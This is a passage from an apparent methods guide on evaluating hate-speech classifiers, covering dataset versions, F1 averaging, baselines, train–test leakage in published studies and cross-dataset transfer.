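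These differences change the scores even when the model stays the same. Labelling every tweet "neither" gives an accuracy of 0.68 on the released labels and 0.74 on the tweets Bodapati and colleagues had left. Macro F1 over the three classes is close to useless on their version because it has only 17 racist tweets. If these are divided among five test sets, some sets get only three. If a model has no false positives for that class, finding all three tweets instead of two raises the class F1 from 0.80 to 1.00 and macro F1 by almost 7 points.

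Bodapati and colleagues used weighted F1, and BERT and a CNN scored almost the same on average across their five test sets (0.825 and 0.827). On the fuller copy that Abusaqer and colleagues used, BERT's accuracy was 4.6 points above the best CNN's. The missing racist tweets may partly explain this, but the teams also trained their models differently, and nobody can separate the two causes using the published scores.

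Datasets released as text don't shrink when tweets disappear from Twitter. Evans and colleagues found that 46,139 of the 99,996 tweets in the Founta data were no longer on Twitter, but the dataset's creators had also shared the text in a separate file. So Malik and colleagues could use about 100,000 tweets, while Lee and colleagues, who downloaded theirs from Twitter, had 70,904.

Even a dataset released as a text file can exist in several versions. The public Davidson file has 24,783 tweets, *Transfer Learning for Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2019) lists 22,304, and MacAvaney and colleagues mention a commonly used subset of 14,510. In *In Data We Trust*, Madukwe, Gao and Xue (2020) attribute such differences to preprocessing and to the form in which researchers release their data.

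The safest remedy is to rerun the older model on the tweets one has. Pereira-Kohatsu, Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Monitoring Hate Speech in Twitter*, could get only about 11,000 of the Waseem tweets and decided that a comparison with published results was impossible. They instead ran the code of an earlier model on their own 6,000 Spanish tweets. It had an AUC of 0.788, against 0.828 for their network. The comparison uses the same posts but is not quite even, because their network had word vectors trained on two million unlabelled tweets, while the older model learned its vectors from the labelled tweets alone.

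### Four tasks from one file

The Davidson file has three labels, and researchers have turned them into at least four tasks.

- Some keep hate, offensive and neither apart, as Malik and colleagues did in their main experiment.
- Abusaqer and colleagues merged hate with offensive.
- Gröndahl and colleagues merged offensive with neither, and so does *Predictive Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection on Twitter* (2018).
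- Others delete the offensive tweets. Malik and colleagues did this for a later experiment, and *SWE2* (2024) does it too, with slightly fewer tweets in both remaining classes.

The hard part of the original task is telling hateful tweets from offensive ones. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, BERT's F1 was 0.94 for offensive tweets and 0.48 for hateful ones. Merging the two classes or deleting the offensive tweets removes the need to make this distinction.

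Malik and colleagues show the size of the effect within one study. Their best ELECTRA model (a relative of BERT, pretrained to spot words that another network has swapped in) has a macro F1 of 0.76 with three labels and 0.94 without the offensive tweets. The GloVe CNN goes from 0.69 to 0.90. The easier task raises both scores and shrinks the gap between the models from 7 points to 4.

Abusaqer and colleagues merge hate and offensive into one class, and the F1 of 0.979 they report for BERT is for that class alone. Their published precision, recall and accuracy imply a macro F1 of about 0.94. So the choice of score accounts for roughly 4 of the 22 points between 0.76 and 0.98. Most of the other 18 probably come from the labels, though the two teams also trained BERT differently.

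Merging can be reasonable for a platform that removes offensive posts anyway, since it doesn't need to tell them from hateful ones. But annotators had labeled 93% of the tweets in the merged "hateful" class as offensive and not hateful, so a high score on that class is weak evidence that a model can detect hate speech. Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues (2022), in *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection*, warn that models trained on such broad labels tend to learn the frequent categories, such as insults, and do worse on hate.

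### What a constant answer scores

A useful first step with any published score is to calculate what a program would score by always giving the same answer. If the largest class makes up a share *p* of the data, a program that always outputs that class has an accuracy of *p*. Its precision for the class is also *p* and its recall is 1, so the class F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). All other classes have an F1 of zero. Weighted F1 is therefore *p* × 2*p*/(1 + *p*), and macro F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*) divided by the number of classes.

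With the three Davidson labels, *p* is 19,190/24,783 = 0.774. The F1 for "offensive" is 1.549/1.774 = 0.873, which gives a weighted F1 of 0.68 and a macro F1 of 0.29.

| Davidson labels | Class sizes | Constant answer | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hate, offensive, neither | 1,430 / 19,190 / 4,163 | "offensive" | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| hate and offensive merged | 20,620 / 4,163 | "hateful" | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
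| offensive and neither merged | 1,430 / 23,353 | "not hate" | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| offensive deleted | 1,430 / 4,163 | "neither" | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

In the second row, the F1 of the "hateful" class alone is 0.91. BERT's 0.979 is 7 points higher, and logistic regression's 0.968 is 6 points higher. In the third row, a program that detects nothing has a weighted F1 of 0.91, the same as Malik and colleagues report for BERT with all three labels.

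The formula can also reveal a failed baseline. The largest collection that Abusaqer and colleagues used has 451,709 posts, 82.2% of them non-hateful. A classifier that labels every post non-hateful would score an accuracy of 0.822 and a weighted F1 of 0.742 on it. Their simpler CNN, with Word2Vec vectors, scores 0.823 and 0.744, so it must have flagged almost no posts as hateful. BERT's weighted F1 of 0.906 is 16 points above the simpler CNN's, but only 3 points above that of another CNN in the same study, which has filters of three heights. Using the simpler CNN as the baseline therefore makes BERT's gain five times as large.

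### Macro or weighted F1

Malik and colleagues report both weighted and macro F1, and the two lead to different conclusions on the three-class Davidson data. Boosted trees on TF-IDF features trail BERT by 1 point of weighted F1 (0.90 against 0.91) but by 6 points of macro F1 (0.70 against 0.76).

The class sizes explain how both can be true. A 6-point lead in the average of three classes is an 18-point lead in their sum. If all 18 points were in the hate class, which holds 5.8% of the tweets, weighted F1 would rise by 18 × 0.058 = 1.0 point, which matches the observed rise. If all 18 were in the offensive class, it would rise by 14 points. Other breakdowns also fit the rounded scores, but a lead mostly in the hate class agrees with what Mishra and colleagues found when they compared BERT with a CNN.

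Choosing between macro and weighted F1 can reverse a ranking. A smaller BERT with a CNN on top has a macro F1 of 0.75 and a weighted F1 of 0.87. It beats the boosted trees by 5 points on one score and loses by 3 on the other, so a team that picked the score after seeing the results could report either model as the better one.

Weighted F1, like accuracy, measures how well a model labels posts overall when the classes appear in the dataset's proportions. People seldom want to know this, because those proportions depend on how the dataset builders searched for posts. Macro F1 shows whether a model can handle every class, including the rare one, and is the better default for comparing models on these datasets. Its drawback is that a third of the score depends on the few hateful tweets in the test set. It also counts a point gained on "neither" as much as a point gained on hate.

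### Precision and recall for the hate class

For many uses, neither average is enough. A missed hateful post stays online, while a false alarm penalises someone who did nothing wrong, and Fortuna and colleagues point out that both errors often harm marginalised communities most. F1 weights precision and recall equally, so a model with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4 has the same F1 as one with those numbers swapped.

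Pereira-Kohatsu and colleagues built their system for Spain's National Office Against Hate Crimes, which wanted a small number of tweets that really contained hate. The team therefore flagged a tweet only if the network's output was above 0.7. Precision was 0.784 and recall 0.333, for an F1 of 0.47. The model would look poor in a table of F1 scores, although it did what the office had asked for.

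Reporting precision and recall separately also lets readers adjust for a different mix of posts. The invented classifier from the first section found 60 of 100 hateful posts and wrongly flagged 60 of 900 harmless ones, so its precision was 0.50. If only 1% of posts were hateful and its error rates stayed the same, then among 1,000 posts it would find 6 of the 10 hateful ones and wrongly flag 66 of the 990 harmless ones. Recall would still be 0.60, but precision would drop to 6/72, or 0.08. Papers should therefore report the share of hateful posts in the test set alongside hate-class precision.

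### Checking which class an F1 belongs to

If a paper on a two-class task reports precision, recall and accuracy, a reader can work out which class the scores describe by calculating that class's share of the data. On the Waseem data, Abusaqer and colleagues report a precision of 87.84%, a recall of 90.79%, an accuracy of 85.24% and an F1 of 0.893 for BERT. These figures imply that the scored class makes up about 68% of the tweets tested. In their copy of the data, 67.6% of the tweets are non-hateful and 32.4% are hateful, so the scores appear to describe the non-hateful class.

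Suppose the scores are for the hateful class, and take 1,000 tweets, 324 of them hateful. A recall of 90.79% means BERT found 294 of the hateful tweets and missed 30. A precision of 87.84% means it flagged 294/0.8784 = 335 tweets, 41 of them wrongly. That makes 71 errors and an accuracy of 92.9%, nearly 8 percentage points above the published figure.

If the scores are instead for the 676 non-hateful tweets, BERT classified 614 of them correctly and wrongly flagged 62. At a precision of 0.8784, it labelled 614/0.8784 = 699 tweets non-hateful, 85 of which were hateful. The 147 errors give an accuracy of 85.3%, which matches the reported accuracy apart from rounding and the averaging over five test sets.

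The same reasoning fits in one line. With precision *P*, recall *R* and accuracy *A*, the share of the class that the scores describe is

(1 − *A*) / (1 + *R*/*P* − 2*R*).

This gives 67.8% for BERT and between 67.6% and 67.9% for the other four transformers in the study, so a misprint in a single row is unlikely. The conclusion is still an inference from the arithmetic.

On this reading, BERT flagged 301 tweets as hateful. It found 239 of the 324 that were hateful and missed 85. That gives a hate-class precision of 0.79, a recall of 0.74 and an F1 of about 0.76, whereas a reader of the results would have assumed an F1 of 0.89.

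One can calculate the other models' hate-class F1 from their accuracy and published F1. Logistic regression classified 824 of every 1,000 tweets correctly and made 176 errors. With that many errors, its published F1 of 0.880 requires 642 correct outputs in a single class, which must be the non-hateful class because only 324 of the 1,000 tweets are hateful. The other 182 correct outputs are therefore hateful tweets, which gives a hate-class F1 of 364/(364 + 176) = 0.67.

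| Waseem data, two classes | Logistic regression | Best CNN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published F1 (non-hateful class) | 0.880 | 0.865 | 0.893 |
| Accuracy | 0.824 | 0.807 | 0.852 |
| Hate-class F1 (inferred) | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

BERT's lead over logistic regression is about 1 point in the published F1 and 9 points in the hate-class F1, so the published F1 understates BERT's advantage here. Some of the 9-point gap may be due to decision thresholds, because logistic regression found only 56% of the hateful tweets, with a precision of 84%.

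The formula gives 83% for the merged Davidson data and 27% for the insult comments. These are the shares of the hateful class, so those F1 scores describe hate or insults. For the combined 48,049 posts it gives 57.8%, which is also the hateful share. This suggests that the team did not reverse the Waseem labels when they merged the datasets, because the share would then have been 70%.

A weighted average can be recognised because weighted recall equals accuracy. Weighted recall multiplies each class's recall by its share of the posts and adds the results, which gives the number of correct outputs divided by the number of posts. For the transformers on the three largest collections, Abusaqer and colleagues list recall and accuracy figures that agree to the last digit, so those F1 scores must be weighted averages. Their comparison across datasets therefore reports three different quantities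 as "F1", and part of the difference between datasets comes from the formula.

### An unexplained 0.91

The same kind of arithmetic helps with the scores that MacAvaney and colleagues report on the Davidson data, where an ensemble of CNNs has a macro F1 of 0.912 and BERT has 0.892. They say they kept the original multi-class labels and used the standard split that Davidson and colleagues provide, but the public file has no split. They also dismiss another team's macro F1 of 0.94 because that team had merged the hate and offensive labels.

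The ensemble's accuracy is 0.922, or 78 errors per 1,000 tweets. At the full dataset's class proportions, 1,000 tweets would include 774 offensive, 168 neither and 58 hateful. Macro F1 is highest if all 78 errors are offensive tweets labelled "neither". The F1 scores are then 0.95 for offensive, 0.81 for neither and 1.00 for hate, which average 0.92. A macro F1 of 0.912 is not believable, because the ensemble would need an F1 of about 0.97 on hate, the class on which BERT got 0.48 in Mishra and colleagues' experiment.

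Merged labels don't explain the score either. With hate and offensive in one class, the highest macro F1 that 78 errors allow is 0.88.

The remaining explanation is that the test set had a different mix of classes from the full file. The subset of 14,510 tweets that they mention is an obvious candidate if its classes are more even, but they do not say they used it, and we cannot establish the cause from the article. The ensemble and BERT scores can still be compared with each other, since both models were tested on the same tweets, but not with the 0.76 of Malik and colleagues.

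## Splitting the data so that the test is new to the model

Leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the model during training or influences the choice between models. The test set then can't show how well the model would classify future posts. Leakage often favours the newer model, because it tends to occur in a processing step that the baseline doesn't have.

Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, re-examined two neural models with some of the best published results on the Waseem tweets, with F1 scores of at least 0.93. They ran the original code, got almost the same scores, and found that test data had leaked into training in both cases.

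### Word vectors trained on the test tweets

Badjatiya, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Hate Speech Detection in Tweets*, built their best classifier in two stages. They first trained a recurrent network to label tweets as racist, sexist or neither. Each word started as a vector of 200 random numbers, which training adjusted along with the network's other weights. They then kept the word vectors, discarded the rest of the network, and trained boosted decision trees to predict each tweet's label from the average of its word vectors.

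Ten-fold cross-validation kept the test tweets out of the trees' training data. But the recurrent network had trained on the whole dataset, including the labels of the test tweets, and its word vectors passed some of that information to the trees.

As an invented example, suppose that one of the 200 numbers has come to measure sexism, and that the trees label a tweet "sexist" if that number averages above 0.15 across the tweet's words. A ten-word test tweet contains a hashtag that occurs in no other tweet, and its other nine words have a value of 0.10 each. If the network trains only on the training tweets, the hashtag keeps its random starting value, say 0, so the tweet's average is 0.09 and the output is "neither". If the network also trains on this tweet and its label, the hashtag's value might rise to 0.90. The average is then 0.18 and the output is "sexist", which is correct only because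 the network was trained on the tweet's label.

Arango and colleagues trained the network on the training tweets alone and kept the other settings the same. Macro F1 fell from 0.931 to 0.731. The model found 87.5% of the sexist tweets with the leak and 47.8% without it.

The original results contain a hint of the problem. Badjatiya and colleagues were surprised that, with the trees on top, random starting vectors did slightly better than pretrained GloVe vectors. Adding the trees raised the scores of their three kinds of network by 5 to 13 points with random vectors, but only by 2 to 4 points with GloVe. If they trained all the vectors the same way, the leak would explain this, since everything useful in a random vector must come from the labelled tweets. The leak may also explain why Gröndahl and colleagues, who describe training the recurrent network on the training data only, could not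 reproduce the gain from the trees.

### Does the corrected network still beat an SVM?

Badjatiya and colleagues reported a gain of about 18 points over logistic regression on character n-grams (0.930 against 0.753). Their results also include a TF-IDF SVM that gave extra weight to the rarer classes and scored 0.816. The gain over this stronger baseline was 11 points, even with the leak.

All these scores are weighted averages, so they should not be compared with the corrected macro F1 of 0.731. Arango and colleagues also report a "micro average" of 0.807 for the corrected model. In a task with one label per tweet, micro-averaged precision, recall and F1 all equal accuracy, but the reported values are 0.823, 0.821 and 0.807. Weighting the three class F1 scores by class size gives 0.806, so the "micro average" is almost certainly a weighted average.

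| Model on the Waseem tweets | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Recurrent network and trees, with the leak | 0.930 |
| CNN with GloVe vectors | 0.839 |
| TF-IDF and SVM | 0.816 |
| Recurrent network and trees, corrected | 0.807 |
| Logistic regression on character n-grams | 0.753 |

The corrected model scores about 1 point below the SVM, which is too small a difference to rank them. Badjatiya and colleagues report standard deviations of 1 to 2.5 points, and the corrected score comes from a later copy of the data with 14,949 tweets instead of about 16,000. Still, the reported advantage over a linear model disappears. The CNN, which can't have this leak because it has no second stage, scored 2 points above the SVM.

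### Copies made before the split

The second leak is in *Deep Learning for Detecting Cyberbullying Across Multiple Social Media Platforms* (Agrawal and Awekar, 2018). Agrawal and Awekar trained four kinds of neural network on the Waseem tweets, on Wikipedia comments and on 12,000 question-and-answer pairs from Formspring, a site for teenagers. Only 825 of the Formspring pairs contained bullying. Because bullying posts were rare, they oversampled them, including each one three times.

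Oversampling is legitimate within the training set, where it makes each mistake on a rare post count three times. But their code copied the posts before splitting the data, so copies of the same post ended up in both the training and test sets. On Formspring, the F1 of a recurrent network rose from 0.44–0.51, depending on the starting vectors, to about 0.90.

Arango and colleagues calculated how often this happens. If a share *p* of the data goes into the test set, the probability that a hateful tweet has copies on both sides is

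3*p*(1 − *p*)² + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 0.15 this is 0.38. They then imagine a program that flags a test tweet only if the same tweet is in the training set. They assume it would find 38% of the hateful test tweets, which gives an average F1 of 0.66 when the two classes are equally large.

The 38% figure understates the leak because it is a share of all hateful tweets, most of which have all three copies in the training set and so play no part in the test. A hateful tweet in the test set has no copy in the training set only if both its other copies are also in the test set, which has a probability of 0.15² = 0.0225. So about 98% of the hateful tweets in the test set also have a copy in the training set.

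Counting the copies of 1,000 hateful tweets, with rounded numbers, gives the same result:

| Where the three copies are | Tweets | Copies in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| all in training | 614 | 0 |
| two in training, one in test | 325 | 325 |
| one in training, two in test | 57 | 115 |
| all in test | 3 | 10 |

The second and third rows contain 382 tweets, which is the 38%. But the test set has 450 hateful copies, and 440 of them also appear in the training set. If it also has 450 harmless posts, none of which repeats a training post, a lookup table of the hateful training posts would flag those 440 and nothing else. It would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.978 and an F1 of 0.99. Its F1 for harmless posts would also be 0.99, so it would beat both published models without any knowledge of language.

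When Arango and colleagues split the tweets first and copied only the training tweets, macro F1 fell from 0.945 to 0.796. These are the class scores for both models:

| F1 | Badjatiya, leaking | Badjatiya, corrected | Agrawal, leaking | Agrawal, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.961 | 0.881 | 0.934 | 0.883 |
| Racist | 0.940 | 0.702 | 0.954 | 0.750 |
| Sexist | 0.893 | 0.609 | 0.946 | 0.755 |
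| Macro average | 0.931 | 0.731 | 0.945 | 0.796 |

Agrawal and Awekar concluded that neural networks clearly outperform traditional models, but the large advantage came from the copies made by oversampling. Without oversampling, their most complex network had an F1 between 0.70 and 0.76 for racism and between 0.59 and 0.65 for sexism. Their SVM on single words, apparently also trained without copied posts, scored higher on both, with 0.772 for racism and 0.758 for sexism. On the other two datasets, the network led the best traditional model by 2 to 3 points.

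Even the corrected network, at 0.750 and 0.755, is slightly behind that SVM, but the network's weighted F1 of 0.843 is nearly 3 points above the TF-IDF SVM of Badjatiya and colleagues. Since these scores come from different experiments, the safest conclusion is that the corrected networks and the linear models are roughly level. Oversampling may also have a real benefit, because the corrected network scores at least 10 points higher on sexism than the version without copies.

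Class weights give the same benefit without copying any posts. In the SVM's training formula, giving the hateful class a weight of three triples *C* for each hateful post, which adds exactly the same penalty as three copies of the post. Most neural network libraries also accept class weights.

Repeating an experiment does not necessarily expose a leak. In *Cyberbullying Detection in Social Networks Using Deep Learning Based Models*, Dadvar and Eckert (2018) reproduced Agrawal and Awekar's experiments with the same models and setup, which would also reproduce the copies. Testing on new data is more revealing. When Dadvar and Eckert applied a model trained on tweets to YouTube comments, its F1 was 0.15, according to Arango and colleagues.

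Datasets can also contain copies that no researcher made, such as the retweets in the updated Founta data. An ordinary random split puts many of these retweets in the test set and the tweets they repeat in the training set, or the reverse.

### Two accounts and most of the hateful tweets

Even if every tweet is unique, information can leak between the training and test sets when the same people wrote tweets in both. Arango and colleagues found that 1,590 accounts had written the 14,949 tweets in their copy of the Waseem data. One account wrote 44% of the sexist tweets, and another wrote 96% of the racist ones. Together, these two wrote about 65% of the 4,839 hateful tweets. People have favourite words, hashtags and subjects, so a model can score well by learning to recognise these two writers.

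Suppose a program flags every tweet from these two accounts and nothing else, and all their tweets are hateful. It finds 3,145 hateful tweets, misses 1,694 and has no false positives. Its F1 is 0.79 for the hateful class and 0.92 for the other, with a macro average of 0.86. Arango and colleagues report 0.87 for a similar program that also distinguishes racist from sexist tweets. A text classifier has to infer the author from the wording, so it would gain less from authorship than this program does.

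They then made three splits in which no account had tweets in both the training and test sets, and merged the racist and sexist labels. Macro F1 averaged 0.439 for the model of Badjatiya and colleagues and 0.349 for that of Agrawal and Awekar. The first model detected 15% of the hateful tweets and the second detected 3.5%.

These scores are very low, but the splits themselves are partly responsible:

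| Split | Hateful share, training | Hateful share, test | Macro F1 of always answering "not hateful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 33% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 27% | 59% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 27% | 66% | 0.26 |

In the second and third splits, the models were trained mostly on harmless tweets and tested mostly on hateful ones. A classifier that always answers "not hateful" gets an average macro F1 of 0.32 across the three splits. Agrawal and Awekar's network scores only 3 points higher, and the other model 12 points higher.

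There are also very few authors. In the third split, the training set has every sexist account except the most prolific one, so almost all the hateful test tweets come from a single person, and the result depends heavily on how that person writes. Separating authors can also separate subjects, because someone who tweets mostly about a cooking show uses different words from someone who tweets about religion. Some of the drop may therefore come from the change of subject rather than the loss of a familiar author. So 0.439 is not a good estimate of how the model would do on a typical new user, though it shows that the ordinary split was far too easy.

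Arango and colleagues kept the original hyperparameters in all these experiments and left further tuning to future work. They also did not rerun any linear model. Like a network, an SVM can learn one author's favourite hashtag, in its case by giving the hashtag a large weight. Its score would therefore probably also fall when the training and test sets share no authors, but it is unknown whether it would fall further than the networks' scores.

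### A repaired training set

Arango and colleagues reduced the influence of prolific accounts by limiting each one to 250 tweets per class, which left 5,576 tweets. They then added the 1,430 hateful tweets from the Davidson data. On the combined data, with no author in both the training and test sets, the two models had macro F1 scores of 0.784 and 0.758.

Adding only hateful tweets creates a new problem with these scores. All the harmless tweets come from the Waseem data, while about half of the hateful ones come from Davidson. A model can label the Davidson tweets correctly by learning which dataset a tweet is from, and the lexicon terms in those tweets would make that easy.

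A test on 9,000 English tweets from HatEval avoids this shortcut. Training on the original Waseem data gave F1 scores for hateful tweets of 0.21 and 0.22 for the two models. Training on the repaired data raised these to 0.53 and 0.62. But 42% of the HatEval tweets are hateful, so flagging every tweet as hateful would give an F1 of 0.59, which is higher than the first model's score and only 3 points lower than the second's.

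Macro F1 rose much less, from 0.475 to 0.516 and from 0.472 to 0.541. The repaired training set has a higher share of hateful tweets, and the models trained on it flag many more posts, including 58% to 68% of the harmless ones. The models probably did improve somewhat, but most of the rise in the hateful-class score comes from flagging more posts.

Few researchers can split the data by author, because most public datasets omit user identifiers. Davidson and colleagues supplied their identifiers privately on request. The HatEval organisers declined to share theirs, citing privacy law and arguing that hate speech detection should focus on language, not users.

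### Does BERT's lead survive on a second dataset?

In a cross-dataset test, a model trains on one dataset and is scored on another. This removes shared authors and nearly all duplicates without needing identifiers. It also changes the labelling rule, so a low score can mean that the two groups of annotators disagreed about what counts as hate.

Malik and colleagues ran such tests on the Davidson data, the Founta data and the set of 32,000 tweets labelled for racism or sexism. They reduced each to two classes, deleting the offensive tweets from Davidson and merging "abusive" with "hateful" in Founta. They tested GloVe networks, a two-layer version of BERT and a small ELECTRA, but not a linear model or the full-size BERT. The scores below are macro F1 for versions with a CNN on top, and the last column is the score for always answering "not hateful".

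| Training data | Test data | GloVe CNN | Small BERT | ELECTRA | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | Davidson | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Davidson | Founta | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Davidson | racism/sexism | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Founta | racism/sexism | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Racism/sexism | Davidson | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

The transformers beat the CNN by more than 20 points when trained on Founta and tested on Davidson, but by only 2 points on Founta's own test set (0.93 against 0.91). Most of this difference would not have appeared in a test within one dataset. When the models are trained on Davidson and tested on Founta, the CNN leads by 4 to 5 points. Malik and colleagues suggest that Founta is good training data for Davidson because it is larger and covers abuse as well as hate, while the hateful tweets in Davidson are too narrow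 a sample to help with Founta.

The transformers also beat the CNN when trained on Founta and tested on the racism and sexism tweets, by 7 or 8 points. But they scored only 0.49 and 0.50, hardly better than always giving the same answer, so this lead has little practical value. In the sixth combination, training on the racism and sexism tweets and testing on Founta, the best model scored 0.47, and the GloVe networks did about as well as the transformers.

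In their replication, Gröndahl and colleagues trained each older model on its original dataset and tested it on the other three, where it performed badly.

| Model and training data | Own test set | Wikipedia | Davidson | Waseem | Refugees and Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Wikipedia | 0.86 | – | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| CNN with recurrent layer, Waseem | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.28 | – | 0.44 |
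| Recurrent network, Waseem | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.33 | – | 0.47 |

Most of these scores are lower than a model would get by always answering "not hateful", because the models flag far too many texts. Labeling every Wikipedia comment an attack would give a macro F1 of 0.105, and the CNN scores only 0.14. Of the two networks trained on Waseem, the CNN scores 5 points higher than the recurrent network on Waseem's own test data but 3 to 9 points lower on the other datasets. Only one network, a simple one, was trained on the same data as logistic regression, the Wikipedia comments. It used the same character n-grams, and the two models scored within 1 point of each other on all three other datasets. No linear model was trained on the same data as the CNN or the recurrent network, so these tests don't show whether either transfers better than a linear model.

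Gröndahl and colleagues also found that one apparent success was accidental. Another copy of the CNN, trained on the small set of tweets about refugees and Muslims, correctly left 89% of Davidson's offensive tweets unflagged, compared with between 23% and 40% for other models. Over 40% of the words in those tweets were missing from the CNN's vocabulary. It replaced each one with the same "unknown word" symbol, which it had learned to associate with harmless posts.

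Agrawal and Awekar's paper has a similar contrast. Their network trained on tweets had an F1 of 0.07 on Formspring and 0.10 on Wikipedia when they applied it without further training. When they reused its word vectors and trained a new network on the target data, F1 rose to 0.94 or 0.95. They took this as a sign that the vectors transfer well. But the new networks were again trained on oversampled posts, presumably with copies in both the training and test sets, an advantage the direct transfer did not have.

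### Other evidence on transfer

Yin and Zubiaga review a dozen cross-dataset studies and find that BERT and related models usually transfer best. In one of these studies, BERT's macro F1 fell by 2 to 30 points across four datasets, a smaller drop than other teams found for older networks. But an SVM, or a simple model that averages word vectors, sometimes beats BERT on a new dataset. Yin and Zubiaga warn against firm conclusions, because few studies test several models on the same datasets.

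The kind of abuse also matters, because a model can transfer well to swearing but badly to hate. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, trained a classifier, a version of BERT according to Yin and Zubiaga, on Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. It recognised 94% of the abusive tweets in the Founta data, including all of those on an explicitly offensive topic, but correctly classified only 26% of the few normal tweets on that topic. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko conclude that the Wikipedia data is not well suited to detecting racist or sexist tweets.

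Large language models offer a way to avoid learning one dataset's labelling rule. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) have a language model answer ten yes-or-no questions about a post, such as whether it targets a protected group, and a small decision tree turns the answers into a label. Fine-tuned models usually score higher on the dataset they trained on, but the checklist's scores drop less on other datasets, where it matches or beats the fine-tuned models for several training sets. Any model trained on large amounts of web text may also have been trained on the public test posts, and splitting the data later cannot undo that.

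BERT's advantage on new data looks real but uneven, and it is mostly an advantage over other neural networks. Malik and colleagues, who give the clearest example of it, did not test a linear model on a second dataset.

### What happened at HatEval

Participants in HatEval 2019 did not have the test set labels. The official macro F1 scores from Basile and colleagues are much lower than most scores researchers report on their own splits.

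| HatEval entry | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | 0.367 | 0.370 |
| TF-IDF SVM with default settings | 0.451 | 0.701 |
| Median of all entries | 0.450 | 0.701 |
| Best entry described as using BERT or a similar model | 0.535 | 0.729 |
| Winner | 0.651 | 0.730 |

The English winner combined a simple classifier, an SVM with an RBF kernel, with sentence vectors from a pretrained network, Google's Universal Sentence Encoder. The BERT-like entry came fourth, almost 12 points behind, although its language model had been trained on 50 million tweets. In Spanish, two linear SVMs tied for first, one-tenth of a point ahead of a BERT adapted to Twitter. Even the untuned Spanish baseline was within 3 points of the winners.

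BERT was only a few months old at the time, but later runs did no better in English. Wizwand's benchmark page *Abusive language detection on HatEval (test)* lists a fine-tuned BERT at 0.480 and HateBERT, a version further pretrained on posts from banned Reddit communities, at 0.516. BERT's F1 for the hateful class is 0.633, which implies only 0.327 for the other class. Like the models of Arango and colleagues, it flags far too many harmless tweets.

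Several teams' own tests led them to expect better results. *LT3 at SemEval-2019 Task 5* (2019) reports good performance on the training data but "a considerable drop in recall" on the test set. Zhang, Wojatzki and colleagues (2019), in *ltl.uni-due at SemEval-2019 Task 5*, compared shallow and deep models on the English data, submitted the best one, an SVM, and came 23rd out of 69. MacAvaney and colleagues report 0.745 for BERT on HatEval, 9 points above the official winner. The most likely explanation is that they tested on posts from the released training or development data, where the task is easier.

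About 42% of the tweets are hateful in both the training and the test set, so a shift in that share can't explain the drop. But the tweets themselves differ. Most of the training tweets about women came from two earlier competitions on misogyny, whereas the organisers collected the other tweets mainly between July and September 2018. Among the hateful English tweets about women, the share that target an individual is 65% in the training set and 81% in the test set. The official test was therefore partly a cross-dataset test, at least for tweets about women. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the Spanish data shows similar shifts and the scores there stayed high.

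The organisers also found that the three best English systems all misclassified the same 569 tweets, about 19% of the test set. Of these, 89% were harmless tweets that the systems had flagged. In one, a woman quoted her mother calling herself a "bitch" as a joke. The word is one of the most common search terms in the collection, and a model that relies on it will do well only if new tweets use it in the same way.

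### An order of operations that prevents leakage

Most of these leaks come from doing the right things in the wrong order. The following order avoids them.

1. **Remove duplicates.** Delete repeated posts before anything else, ignoring differences in capital letters, links and user names, so that retweets count as repeats.
2. **Split by author.** If identifiers are available, assign whole accounts to the training, validation or test set. Check that each part has several authors per class and a similar share of hateful posts. If a few people wrote most of a class, as in the Waseem data, no split can fix that and a different dataset is the better choice.
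3. **Save the split.** Store the list of posts in each part and use the same list for every model, including the baseline.
4. **Learn features from the training set only.** This applies to word vectors, the vocabulary, feature selection and the document counts in TF-IDF. Document counts use no labels, so including the test posts there usually does little harm, but there is no reason to do it. In cross-validation, repeat this step in every round.
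5. **Balance the classes in the training set only.** Use class weights, or copy posts after the split. Copies in the validation set would favour whichever settings memorise best.
6. **Choose settings on the validation set.** That includes the hyperparameters, the number of training passes and the threshold for flagging a post.
7. **Score the test set once.** A team that tries twenty versions on the test set and reports the best has used it for selection.
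8. **Run the finished models on a second dataset.** Do this without further training, and include the linear baseline.

A lookup table is a good check after step 5. It assigns each test post the label of an identical training post, or the largest class if there is none. If the training and test sets share no posts, it scores the same as always predicting the largest class. On the split that Agrawal and Awekar used, it would have scored close to 0.99. If the posts' authors are known, a second table that assigns each test post its author's most frequent training label will show whether the same people wrote posts in both sets.

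## Building a strong linear baseline

Once the split is saved, the first model to train is a linear SVM on TF-IDF features, because it needs the least compute. It takes seconds to fit on a dataset of ordinary size, so a team can try a hundred versions in about ten minutes. Even so, many published baselines are a single version with default settings.

### From posts to features

Preprocessing should be light. It is enough to lowercase the text and replace every user name and link with a fixed placeholder, so that the model can't attach weight to particular accounts. Punctuation, hashtags and emoji should stay.

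Heavier cleaning barely improves a linear model. Abusaqer and colleagues removed links, user names, special characters and many common words from their combined data, and turned emoji and numbers into words. Their SVM's accuracy rose from 88.50% to 88.56%, but BERT's F1 fell by 1.7 points. Cleaning the text this heavily for every model therefore puts BERT at a disadvantage.

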